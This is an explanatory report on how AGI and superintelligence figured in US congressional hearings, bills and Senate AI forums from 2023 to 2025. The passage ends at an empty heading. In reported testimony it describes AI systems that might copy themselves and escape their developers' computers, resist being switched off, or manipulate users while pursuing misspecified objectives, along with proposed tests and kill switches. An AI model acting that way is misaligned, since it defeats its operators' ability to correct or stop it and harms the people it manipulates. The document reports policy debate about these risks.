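# Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence in US congressional hearings and bills, 2023 to 2025

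## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and how Congress takes up a subject

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in most domains. Between 2023 and 2025, members of the US Congress questioned witnesses about both, an advisory commission urged Congress to fund a program to acquire AGI, and senators wrote both terms into bills. Those who used these terms may have meant that the United States should develop the technology first, that the government should guard against it, or not very much. It takes some care to tell which, because people disagree about what the terms mean, and because a hearing, a bill and a clause in a signed law commit Congress to very different degrees.

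### The terms

METR's *AGI*, a briefing from around mid-2025 by a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, compiles competing definitions of the term. An early one, from Mark Gubrud's 1997 writing on international security, describes systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels. The lowest, "Emerging", means roughly the ability of an unskilled person at non-physical tasks, and the highest, "Superhuman", means better than every skilled person. They placed the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini available then at the lowest level.

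Other people define AGI in economic terms. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly define it by $100 billion in profits, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has proposed 10% growth in world GDP as the test. METR settled on AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months.

The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. A company could earn $100 billion from a system that does one thing extremely well but fails every test of breadth. ChatGPT was already a kind of AGI on DeepMind's scale, while METR described AGI as hypothetical. So when one witness tells a senator that AGI is three years away and another says thirty, they may disagree about the technology or only about what the word means, and it is often impossible to tell which from the transcript.

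Superintelligence is also hard to define, because people define it by how far it exceeds human ability, and its border with AGI shifts. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, described AGI in its 2024 report as AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. That description is close to the top level of DeepMind's scale, where METR places superintelligence. Two Senate bills contain their own definitions. S. 2938 defines superintelligence more broadly than the ordinary sense, and S. 2604 defines AGI. Even "AI" has no single, widely agreed definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, though Congress has put several into law.

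The bills also use more technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the label passes to new models as they come out. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Drafters like to use it as the threshold for which models a bill covers because developers can count it, unlike intelligence. An evaluation is a structured test of a model for dangerous abilities or behavior.

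Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. METR defines the term more broadly, to include people passively giving up oversight. METR lists loss of control alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass manipulation, and notes that systems well short of AGI could cause milder forms of all of these. A senator who worries that a chatbot might help someone make a pathogen is therefore not necessarily worried about AGI.

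### What a hearing can and cannot show

Witnesses testify before a congressional committee only by invitation or subpoena, and the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, has the main say over which subjects get a hearing. According to a guide in the *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) series from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, committees generally try for a range of views but may invite witnesses who hold only one. Senators in the minority can demand at least one day with witnesses of their own choosing. They rarely invoke that rule formally, and the two parties usually agree on a list. CRS also mentions that committees may invite celebrity witnesses to attract press coverage, which may be one reason to invite the head of a famous AI company.

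The public session makes up only a small part of a hearing's record. A guide to testimony in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) series explains that Senate witnesses generally file a written statement at least a day ahead. Committees seldom limit its length. At the hearing, the witness gives a short spoken summary, and members take turns asking questions, which their staff have often drafted. Carr's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* (2006) notes that House Rule XI includes a five-minute rule for questioning witnesses. The Senate's own rules set no such limit, but several of its committees have adopted one, commonly of five minutes. Afterwards, senators often send further questions in writing, and the committee may print the answers in the published hearing.

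Five minutes of questioning allows for perhaps two or three real exchanges. A member who uses one of them to ask about superintelligence gives up a question about something else, so the choice is evidence of the member's priorities. Never mentioning AGI aloud isn't good evidence of a lack of interest, because the member may have asked about it in writing or run out of time.

A hearing also ends without a vote. Most Senate committees need only one member present to take testimony, so "the committee heard" can mean that one senator did. A bill can move forward without a hearing, and many hearings lead to no bill. A transcript is good evidence of what the chair thought worth a hearing and what individual members worried about, but poor evidence of what Congress as a whole wants.

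### From bill to law

Any member can introduce a bill, so introduction alone means little. The chamber refers the bill to the committee that handles its subject, and most bills go no further. Each committee receives far more bills than it can pursue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), and the chair decides which get attention. The key step for those bills is the markup, a meeting where committee members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote.

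Even then, the bill may never get a floor vote. In the House, majority-party leaders largely choose which bills come up, and most of those go through a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds majority to pass. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes, unless every senator agrees to move faster. Both chambers must pass identical text before the president can sign or veto it, and Congress rarely overrides a veto. If a bill is unfinished when the two-year Congress ends, it dies, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

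Few bills get through this process. The 118th Congress sat from January 2023 to January 2025. For its first session, the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) lists 10,458 bills and 159 joint resolutions, which can also become law. The Record's *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) lists another 5,744 bills and 193 joint resolutions for the second session. The last law in the National Archives' list for the *118th Congress* is number 274, so about 1.7% of the 16,554 proposals became law. More than 40 of those laws only named a post office. The Archives' list for the *119th Congress* has 72 laws from its first session, in 2025, compared with 34 from the first session of the 118th.

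The 1.7% figure is a little misleading because it misses bills that become law as part of other bills. Congress passes fewer laws than it used to, but longer ones. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) reports an average of about 828 bills enacted per Congress in the 1950s and about 355 over the last five full Congresses, while total pages of law had been growing until the 118th. Much of that length comes from smaller bills that members have folded into larger ones. Representative Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat then in the minority, introduced 30 bills in the 118th Congress, and none became law on its own. *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025) found that ten of them had a substantial part of their text enacted inside other bills.

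The bill that most often carried such provisions in that Congress was the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2024. The NDAA is the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year, and the fiscal 2025 edition took up 794 of the 3,236 pages of law from that session, about a quarter. A small bill on AI would need its own floor time and, in the Senate, probably its own 60 votes. As a section of the NDAA, it needs neither. The negotiators have to accept the section, usually after some rewriting, but after that a member who dislikes it would have to vote against the whole defense bill to oppose it. A yes vote on the NDAA is therefore weak evidence of what a member thinks of any one section.

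### What different kinds of text commit Congress to

Even in a signed law, a provision's force depends on how Congress phrased it. The NDAA for fiscal 2026 has provisions phrased in different ways, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes.

In section 5304, Congress expressed its sense that governments need to buy and use commercial spyware responsibly. A "sense of Congress" is an opinion with no force of law, even in an enacted bill, as the Congressional Research Service's *“Sense of” Resolutions and Provisions* (2016) explains, but agencies watch for such statements as an early sign that Congress may legislate if they ignore them.

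Section 1522 requires the Pentagon to send Congress an annual report on its strategy for unified data links. A reporting duty like this doesn't require the agency to change anything else, and sometimes the agency doesn't produce the document either. In the 2019 defense authorization act, Congress directed the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition of AI by August 13 of that year. That December, Aftergood (2019) reported in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security, and More from CRS* that the date had passed without one.

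Section 1532 is a binding rule that forbids the Pentagon to use or acquire AI systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek and several other sources. The Secretary of Defense can still grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. A program to build something also needs money. An authorization act can create the program and set a spending level, but the funds normally come through a separate appropriations act.

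### Three ways to read the record

Congress's actions on AGI can be read in three ways. AGI may be a policy target, something Congress directs or funds the government to build, acquire or adopt. It may be a threat, something Congress directs the government to test for, prevent or defend against. Or it may be a fringe concern, which few members raise and which does not appear in the bills that advance. The table lists the evidence that would support each reading, starting with the evidence that commits Congress least.

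| Evidence | Policy target | Threat | Fringe concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words at a hearing | Members ask how the country can reach AGI first | Members ask how to prevent loss of control | One or two members raise AGI and the rest talk about other things |
| Text of a bill | Sponsors propose a program to build or adopt AGI | Sponsors propose mandatory tests, limits or defenses | Sponsors of AI bills leave AGI out, or their AGI bills attract little support |
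| Votes | A committee or chamber approves the program | A committee or chamber approves the tests or limits | No vote takes place, or members remove the AGI language first |
| Enacted law | An agency gets an order, and money, to pursue AGI | An agency or company gets a binding duty to guard against it | Congress enacts laws on AI that do not touch AGI |

A member can speak about a subject in a few minutes. Writing a bill takes more work, since a sponsor has to decide who must do what and sign the result, but the bill text binds nobody. A vote also puts other members on record, and only enacted law can oblige an agency to act. Within enacted law, the bottom row, the kind of text also matters. A sense of Congress in a signed law carries more weight than any bill that never left committee, because both chambers passed it, but it doesn't require anyone to act. Recommendations from an advisory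 body like the USCC carry less weight than anything in the four rows, because they don't need the agreement of any member of Congress.

Some documents will fit two columns. The text of S. 2604 on congress.wiki assigns a Pentagon steering committee both to examine ways of adopting the technology and to work out defenses against an adversary's use of AGI. These duties are compatible, because a government that expects a rival to build a powerful weapon may well want both the weapon and a defense against it.

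The fringe reading needs the most caution because it relies on what Congress has not done, and most bills die in committee. Congress had not passed broad regulation of any other kind of AI by June 2025 either; *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* records mainly narrower, targeted provisions. The lack of an AGI law is therefore weak evidence by itself. It would be stronger evidence if bills on China, jobs or child safety had got further under the same committee chairs and the same 60-vote hurdle.

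## The Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings of 2023 and 2024

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law is a small panel of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In the 118th Congress, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, meaning the senior member from the minority party. By September 2024 they had called six hearings on AI, according to an announcement from Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. At three of them, AGI came up in testimony from people who were building AI, had recently quit building it, or had spent their careers studying it. Both senators had worked for years on the harms of social media, where they thought Congress had acted too late, and many of their questions reflected their view of AI as a second chance to act in time.

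### May 2023: Altman, Marcus and Montgomery

Blumenthal opened the first hearing, on May 16, 2023, with a recording of his cloned voice. Software had made the clone from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Thirteen senators attended, four of them from outside the subcommittee, and each had seven minutes to question Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of current AI; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

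Blumenthal raised superintelligence in his first round of questions, according to the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He read out a sentence from Altman's blog, published in 2015, that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Blumenthal said Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs," described that effect as his own biggest nightmare in the long term, and asked Altman what his was.

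The blog post was about machines that might wipe people out, not unemployment, but Altman answered the question about jobs. He said that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was "a tool, not a creature" and that it was good at tasks, not whole jobs. He said it would automate some jobs away, but he was optimistic about the ones that would replace them. Montgomery then described IBM's training programs.

Marcus thought that AGI would replace a large fraction of human jobs but that this was "maybe let's say it's 50 years" away, and he said nobody knew the timescale. He then pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not employment and that Altman had never said what it was. When Blumenthal let him respond, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He didn't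 mention extinction or loss of control.

The end of the hearing makes it more likely that Blumenthal understood the sentence he had read out. When Altman said that the challenge of more capable systems was "maybe not super far" off, Blumenthal replied that the two had talked privately and that the danger might be closer than a lot of people appreciated. So he had heard the larger worry but still chose to talk about jobs in public. He may have thought jobs were more urgent, or only easier to explain to voters.

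The other senators mostly asked about harms they already knew about. Amy Klobuchar asked about false information on polling places and about payment for local newspapers. Marsha Blackburn had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of Garth Brooks and wanted to know who would compensate him. Alex Padilla asked about languages other than English, and Cory Booker about the power of a few large companies. Several came back to Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Late in the hearing, Hawley listed AI's potential harms: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of people's behavior and opinions, and damage to elections. When he asked whether he had missed anything, nobody added loss of control.

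Mazie Hirono of Hawaii was the only senator to say "AGI." John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology "to kill all of us." Near the end, Marcus said "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk." Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks and called that appropriate, but he also wanted time for long-term risks.

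Hawley also asked whether AI developers should pause. About two months earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus had signed it, but he told Hawley that he cared more about stopping companies from releasing systems to 100 million people without outside review. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, but he preferred safety standards to a pause of fixed length. Booker said that nobody would pause, since no one could enforce it. Blumenthal objected that American adversaries were moving ahead and that the world wouldn't wait, though neither senator claimed that the United States needed to reach AGI first.

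### Altman's proposal to license powerful models

The proposal to license powerful models outlasted the other ideas from this hearing. Altman suggested combining licensing and testing for models "above a threshold of capabilities" in his opening statement, and senators drew out the details through their questions.

Lindsey Graham of South Carolina pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for AI tools, and Altman and Marcus agreed. Montgomery did not think a new agency was needed, and said only that some of these tools should potentially require a license.

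Kennedy told each witness to name two or three rules in plain English. Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. The agency would also set safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent auditors would check that the model complied. Marcus similarly wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review of medicines, and an agency that could recall products after release. He also wanted public money for research on AI safety.

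Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked how a law would define the models it covered. Altman offered two methods. The easy one was to set a threshold of training compute, which Congress would have to revise, for example by lowering it as developers found more efficient algorithms. He thought it would be more accurate to list dangerous abilities and license any model that had them. When pressed for examples, he named persuading or manipulating people and helping to create new biological agents. Smaller companies, open-source projects and individual researchers working below the cutoff would face lighter rules.

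Hirono said she couldn't imagine a licensing scheme that covered so vast a tool. Altman conceded that requiring labels on AI-generated images doesn't take a licensing agency. Licensing was for later, "as we head towards artificial general intelligence", which he said might take a long time. Hirono agreed that AGI could cause major harms. As Altman explained it, then, his licensing proposal was about AGI from the start, while Graham, who compared AI with faulty ladders, had consumer protection in mind.

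Altman's answers were also not entirely consistent. He told Hirono that licensing was not meant for the models of 2023. But he told Ossoff that a model able to manipulate people should need a license, and he had already told Hawley that these models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns. Depending on the threshold the agency set, GPT-4 might have needed a license immediately.

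Montgomery made the main case against licensing. She wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She argued that existing regulators could start at once, whereas a new agency might delay action on harms that were already happening. Chris Coons of Delaware answered that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she conceded the point. Hirono objected that the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes it hard to set rules by use alone.

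Other senators doubted that any agency would work. Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the companies they regulate, and he proposed letting people harmed by AI sue instead. Marcus thought lawsuits would be too slow because they can take a decade. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor and state attorney general, warned that the companies "will run circles around" a new agency if it lacks scientific expertise.

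Marcus added that a burdensome license might keep small companies out while changing little else. OpenAI was an obvious candidate to benefit from that, and Altman acknowledged that his company could handle burdens a smaller one couldn't. Altman also worried that rules might slow American companies and let China get ahead. That worry had grown by May 2025, when he told a different Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be a disaster.

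### July 2023: Amodei, Bengio and Russell

The subcommittee met again ten weeks later, on July 25, with three witnesses who had more to say about the long term. Blumenthal said people in Connecticut kept telling him that AI was "scary" and were gripped by the idea of an intelligent machine out of control and copying itself. He now took that idea seriously, and spoke of possible human extinction and of a system that resists being switched off. He had also decided that the country needed an AI agency to write rules and fund research on countermeasures. He still called the loss of jobs "one of potentially the worst nightmares."

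Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, grouped the risks of AI by how soon they might arise. He described bias, privacy and misinformation as immediate risks. In the medium term, he said, people might misuse AI that had become good at science and engineering, and in the long term, truly autonomous systems might threaten humanity. He focused his opening statement on the medium-term risks because he considered them both near and severe.

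His evidence was a six-month study of biological weapons that Anthropic had run with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making such a weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and this scarcity helps prevent attacks. The study found that the AI tools of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei said there was a substantial risk that in two to three years AI would fill in all the missing pieces and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. He asked Congress to secure the supply chain for AI chips, require safety tests before models were released, and fund research on testing, since nobody yet knew how to find every dangerous behavior in a model before its release.

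The senators had to take most of this on trust. In the record of the July hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Amodei named neither the experts nor the steps. There are good reasons not to publish a list of what a would-be attacker is missing, but his forecast therefore rested on a private study and on the assumption that recent progress would continue. It didn't depend on AGI, because a system could know a great deal of virology and still be far from matching people at most tasks.

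Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor whose research helped create modern AI, said that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. The leap to systems like ChatGPT had surprised them, and they now believed it could come "within a few years or decades." He was particularly worried that it could come in five years, because that would leave too little time to prepare.

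Bengio told the senators that four things determine how much harm an AI system can do: who has access to it, whether it acts as its developers intend, how intelligent it is, and how much it can affect in the world, for example through the internet. Governments could act on each of them. He wanted licenses, independent audits and far more research on safety. He also wanted secure laboratories to develop defenses against rogue AI. These should be nonprofit, because he didn't want to mix making money with defending humanity, and located in several allied countries, in case one of them stopped being a democracy while it had power over a superhuman AI. With the right regulation, he said, the probability of a rogue AI might fall by a factor of 100. He called this his calculation but didn't explain it to the senators, so it is safer to treat the number as an expert's guess.

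Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made AGI the focus of his testimony more plainly than any other witness. He said AGI was the stated goal of his whole field and defined it as machines that match or exceed human capabilities "in every relevant dimension." That is stricter than OpenAI's definition, which covers only most economically valuable work. He did not consider chatbots like ChatGPT to be AGI, but he thought they were part of what it would require. He estimated the value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, which he called "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward." He gave no date for its arrival in his opening statement.

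Russell argued that people could lose control of an AI system if engineers specified its objective even slightly wrong. The system would pursue the wrong thing, and the more capable it was, the worse the result would be. He called this the King Midas problem. His example was social media, where companies trained algorithms to maximize clicks and the algorithms learned to do it by manipulating users. He considered the problem harder with chatbots, because developers train them to imitate people and don't know what objectives they have absorbed. He had worked for a decade on how people could keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves.

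Russell's proposed remedies included a kill switch that operators must use if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself, and a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people. He also wanted regulators to take any system that broke the rules off the market until its developer could show that it would never break them again. He had heard that about $10 billion a month was going into AGI startups, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. No agency could match that spending, but a company that risked losing its product would have to spend its own money on understanding how the product worked.

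Alan Turing warned in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Russell compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to an email from aliens announcing their arrival. The analogy seems to have stuck with Blumenthal, who called the email "a siren blaring for everyone to hear and see" just before asking his first question, which was about the 2024 election.

### What the senators asked in July

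Most of the first round of questions was about elections. Klobuchar asked how voters would recognize a fake video of a candidate. She then asked about criminals who imitate a granddaughter's voice to get money from her grandmother. Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians' rights. Hawley questioned Amodei about Google, which had reportedly invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10%. In his opening statement, Hawley had said he feared a future in which one, two or three corporations control AI and act as governments unto themselves. His priorities for legislation were workers, children, consumers and national security.

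Blumenthal returned to the long term in the second round, raising the prospect of "superhuman AI." He understood all of the witnesses to agree that it was not decades away, but "perhaps just a couple of years away."

Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for biological misuse by people, and the witnesses had not agreed that it applied to superintelligence. For truly autonomous systems, he now said the time was longer but "might not be a whole lot more." Bengio replied that the timing was very uncertain and that it could take a few years or a couple of decades. Nobody told Blumenthal directly that he was wrong, so a listener could easily have thought that all three experts expected superintelligence by 2025.

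Blumenthal distinguished loss of control from a person's use of AI as an assistant. He described superhuman AI as a system that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own," or decide on its own to poison Washington's water supply. He asked whether countermeasures were humanly possible. Amodei said that measurement had to come first, because a regulator who can't detect a risk can only rubber-stamp. Russell thought that computers might one day have to refuse to run any program they couldn't prove safe, the reverse of how they work now.

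Hawley used his second round of questions to ask about Taiwan, which a large share of the world's AI chips pass through, and about contractors in Kenya who had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour to help train ChatGPT. Amodei said that moving chip production to the United States might take five to seven years, while the most frightening uses of AI, by his forecast, might be two or three years away.

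Blumenthal then asked which rivals were closest to the United States, and Russell named the United Kingdom. Russell said he had been in China a month earlier and thought Americans had slightly overstated the threat. In his view, Chinese companies had mostly built inferior copies, although the government's ambition to lead the world was real. This answer was convenient for a witness who wanted strict regulation, but he could speak from what he had seen in China.

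Accounts of the afternoon's hearing differed considerably. Someone who posted a *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum was surprised by the amount of talk about existential risk. Neither Hawley's office nor Blumenthal's led with superhuman AI. Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), stressed Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, supply chains and offshored jobs. Blumenthal's office began its summary, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, with election security. Press releases are written for voters, so these are better evidence of what the senators thought would interest people at home than of what worried them privately.

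### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework of September 2023

At the July hearing, Blumenthal listed the rules he thought the two parties could agree on: licenses for companies doing high-risk AI development, independent testing and audits, legal limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and transparency about how models work. In September 2023, he and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law. Most of its five parts drew on something a senator or witness had said in the hearings.

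The licensing provisions would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. The body could audit companies that apply for a license. It would also track AI's economic effects, including its effects on employment, which had concerned Blumenthal since May. Conflict-of-interest rules for its staff would partly address Hawley's complaint that regulators end up working for the industry.

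The liability part is closer to Hawley's own idea. The oversight body and private citizens could sue AI companies over harms such as privacy breaches, civil rights violations and sexual deepfakes. Congress would also make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI, and the two senators had already introduced a bill on this, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act.

On national security, the framework calls for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. Under the transparency part, developers would have to disclose their training data and their models' limits, and people would be told when they are dealing with a machine. The final part, on consumers and children, would give people control over their personal data, strictly limit generative AI involving children, and let anyone subject to an important decision by AI request a human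 review.

The framework does not name AGI or superintelligence. The senators may have seen no need to, since its rules for general-purpose models would already cover an AGI developer. Blumenthal and Hawley would have licensed GPT-4, whereas Altman wanted licenses for systems more powerful than those of 2023 and had told Hirono that the reason was progress toward AGI. The senators also left out several measures that the July witnesses had requested with loss of control in mind, such as Russell's kill switch and Bengio's laboratories for defense against rogue AI.

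The subcommittee held a hearing on legislation on September 12. *Oversight of AI* (2023), by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, summarizes the discussion in a list that includes oversight, content moderation, children's safety, national security, workforce effects, competition and intellectual property, but not AGI. The two senators did not put superintelligence into legislative text until two years later, in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025.

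### September 2024: the insiders

For its hearing on September 17, 2024, the subcommittee turned to people who had left AI companies. The committee's hearing page, *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who had been on OpenAI's board; William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff; Margaret Mitchell, a former research scientist at Google AI; and David Evan Harris, an adviser to a California technology policy group. Blumenthal's office had advertised the hearing as being about protecting consumers from the harms of AI, but two of the four witnesses came to talk about AGI.

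In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told the senators that "companies like OpenAI are working towards building" AGI and raising billions of dollars for it, and he read them OpenAI's definition. He believed that someone could plausibly build such a system in as little as three years. He had worked at OpenAI for three years, and TechTarget quotes him on why he left: "I lost faith that by themselves they would make responsible decisions about AGI." OpenAI would say that it was improving, but he and others who had resigned doubted that it would be ready in time. He blamed industry-wide incentives to release products quickly. He asked Congress to require testing before and after release, to make companies share the results, and to protect whistleblowers.

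*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) describes a gap between what people say inside the leading companies and what the public hears, and AGI was one of the topics where it was widest. Outsiders tended to hear the term as science fiction or marketing, while the companies treated it as a serious engineering goal. Many people inside them thought they might reach it in 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could be one to three years away. Toner was reporting other people's expectations, which is weaker evidence about the technology than a forecast of her own would have been. But it is good evidence of what the companies are trying to build, which senators need to know when deciding whether to regulate them.

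These witnesses had a different bias from Altman's. A chief executive who predicts AGI soon may be helping his company raise money. People who resigned over AGI have no such motive, but they aren't representative of AI researchers, because someone who thought AGI was fifty years away would have had little reason to quit over it.

Harris had more immediate concerns. According to *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*, he argued that a single set of federal rules would help the companies themselves, because without it developers would end up in court trying to comply with 50 different state laws. A policy researcher who attended wrote in Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight* that the witnesses stressed it was not too late to act. People who worried about AGI and people who wanted rules for products already on sale agreed on this.

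This time Blumenthal raised AGI himself in his opening statement, calling it even more frightening than the harms people already knew. He said the idea that AI might be at least as smart as people in 10 or 20 years was no longer far off, and that the latest prediction was one to three years. Toner gave the same two ranges but attributed the shorter one only to some people inside the companies.

### How the timelines have held up

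By October 2026 some of the dates that the witnesses gave had passed.

| Witness | Date | Forecast | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | May 2023 | AGI in "maybe" 50 years | About 2073 |
| Amodei | July 2023 | Substantial risk that AI can supply every missing step for large-scale biological attacks in 2 to 3 years | July 2025 to July 2026 |
| Bengio | July 2023 | Human-level AI in a few years or decades, with 5 years as the worrying case | July 2028 for the worrying case |
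| Saunders | September 2024 | AGI plausible in as little as 3 years | September 2027 |
| Toner | September 2024 | Some people inside the companies expect AGI in 1 to 3 years, many in 10 or 20 | September 2025 to September 2027; 2034 to 2044 |

Amodei's forecast is the only one whose full window has closed. It was about what AI would be able to do, so whether an attack has occurred wouldn't settle it. The best early sign came in May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. That fits Amodei's schedule fairly well. But being unable to rule out significant help is a much weaker finding than showing that the model can fill in all the missing pieces, and Anthropic both made the forecast and evaluated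 its own model.

The AGI dates will be harder to check, even when they arrive, because the witnesses did not share a definition of AGI. Marcus's 50 years was barely a forecast. He mentioned the number in passing, to make a point about jobs, and later in the same hearing said that AI that substantially improves itself could come in two years or in twenty.

The shorter timelines mattered to Congress because a regulator takes time to set up. In July 2023 Amodei told Blumenthal he was worried that the country might not be able to build one in time. Congress had not passed a licensing law by July 2026, when the three years he had estimated ended.

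## The Senate's closed forums and AI roadmap, and the House task force report

On September 13, 2023, the day after Blumenthal and Hawley's hearing on legislation, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer of New York began a separate and much larger series of private discussions called the AI Insight Forums. He worked with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four senators brought more than 150 people to nine forums. One was about catastrophic risk, and Schumer used much of it to ask about AGI. The senators published a roadmap for legislation in May 2024, which included about 130 words on AGI.

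### How the forums worked, and why they were closed

The nine forums took place on six days between September and December 2023. The first was general, and the others covered innovation, the workforce, "high impact" uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, copyright and transparency, AI risks, and national security. The four senators moderated the forums and invited every other senator.

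The first forum drew the most attention. Its 31 listed participants included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, along with the heads of the AFL-CIO, the Writers Guild and several civil rights groups. Schumer told reporters that more than 60 senators came to the morning session, according to Axios (2023).

*US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) recounts that Schumer did not think committee hearings were enough for a subject moving this fast. The argument for closing the forums was that participants would speak more candidly. Outside the first forum, Schumer told the press that they had talked to each other "unvarnished" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight*). That is plausible, because a witness at a public hearing gets only a few minutes with each senator, who is often speaking to voters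 at home, and a chief executive has to assume that investors are watching.

Hawley and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, both complained that Schumer had shut the public out of a meeting with the heads of the biggest technology companies. The closed forums also left no transcript, so outsiders have only the written statements, the moderators' summaries, and what participants chose to tell reporters. By contrast, anyone can read the record of the July 2023 hearing and see that Blumenthal overstated how soon his witnesses expected superhuman AI.

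The written statements partly make up for this. According to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), participants could submit up to five pages beforehand. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Chuck Schumer) lists statements from 15 of the 17 participants in the forum on risk.

### The forum on "doomsday scenarios"

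The eighth forum, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios," met on the morning of December 6, 2023. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) set aside an hour for long-term risks and an hour for solutions. He expected the group to discuss the push for AGI, "or super-intelligent AI," which people might come to see as a "digital god." So he treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, although a system could match people at most tasks without being superintelligent.

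He also wanted to know how many breakthroughs it would take to get from ChatGPT to superintelligence, and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed AGI development. He asked everyone to avoid the usual comparisons with electricity, fire, nuclear power and bioweapons, although the statements his guests had written for the event compared AI with electricity, uranium and new drugs.

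People in the room told Axios that Schumer then asked each participant for a "p(doom)", the probability that AGI would be disastrous for humanity. One of them called it "kind of surreal." According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), the answers varied widely and some people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed that the topic had come up but wouldn't share his own number.

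The law firm Akin Gump reported that his questions centered on whether anyone could achieve AGI and whether it should be the biggest concern. Besides the four hosts, Akin Gump's *“Group of Four” Senators Convene AI Forums with Focus on IP* (2023) names only two senators who attended, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla. If that list is complete, senators' attendance had fallen about 90% since the forum with Musk and Zuckerberg.

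### Those who feared AGI

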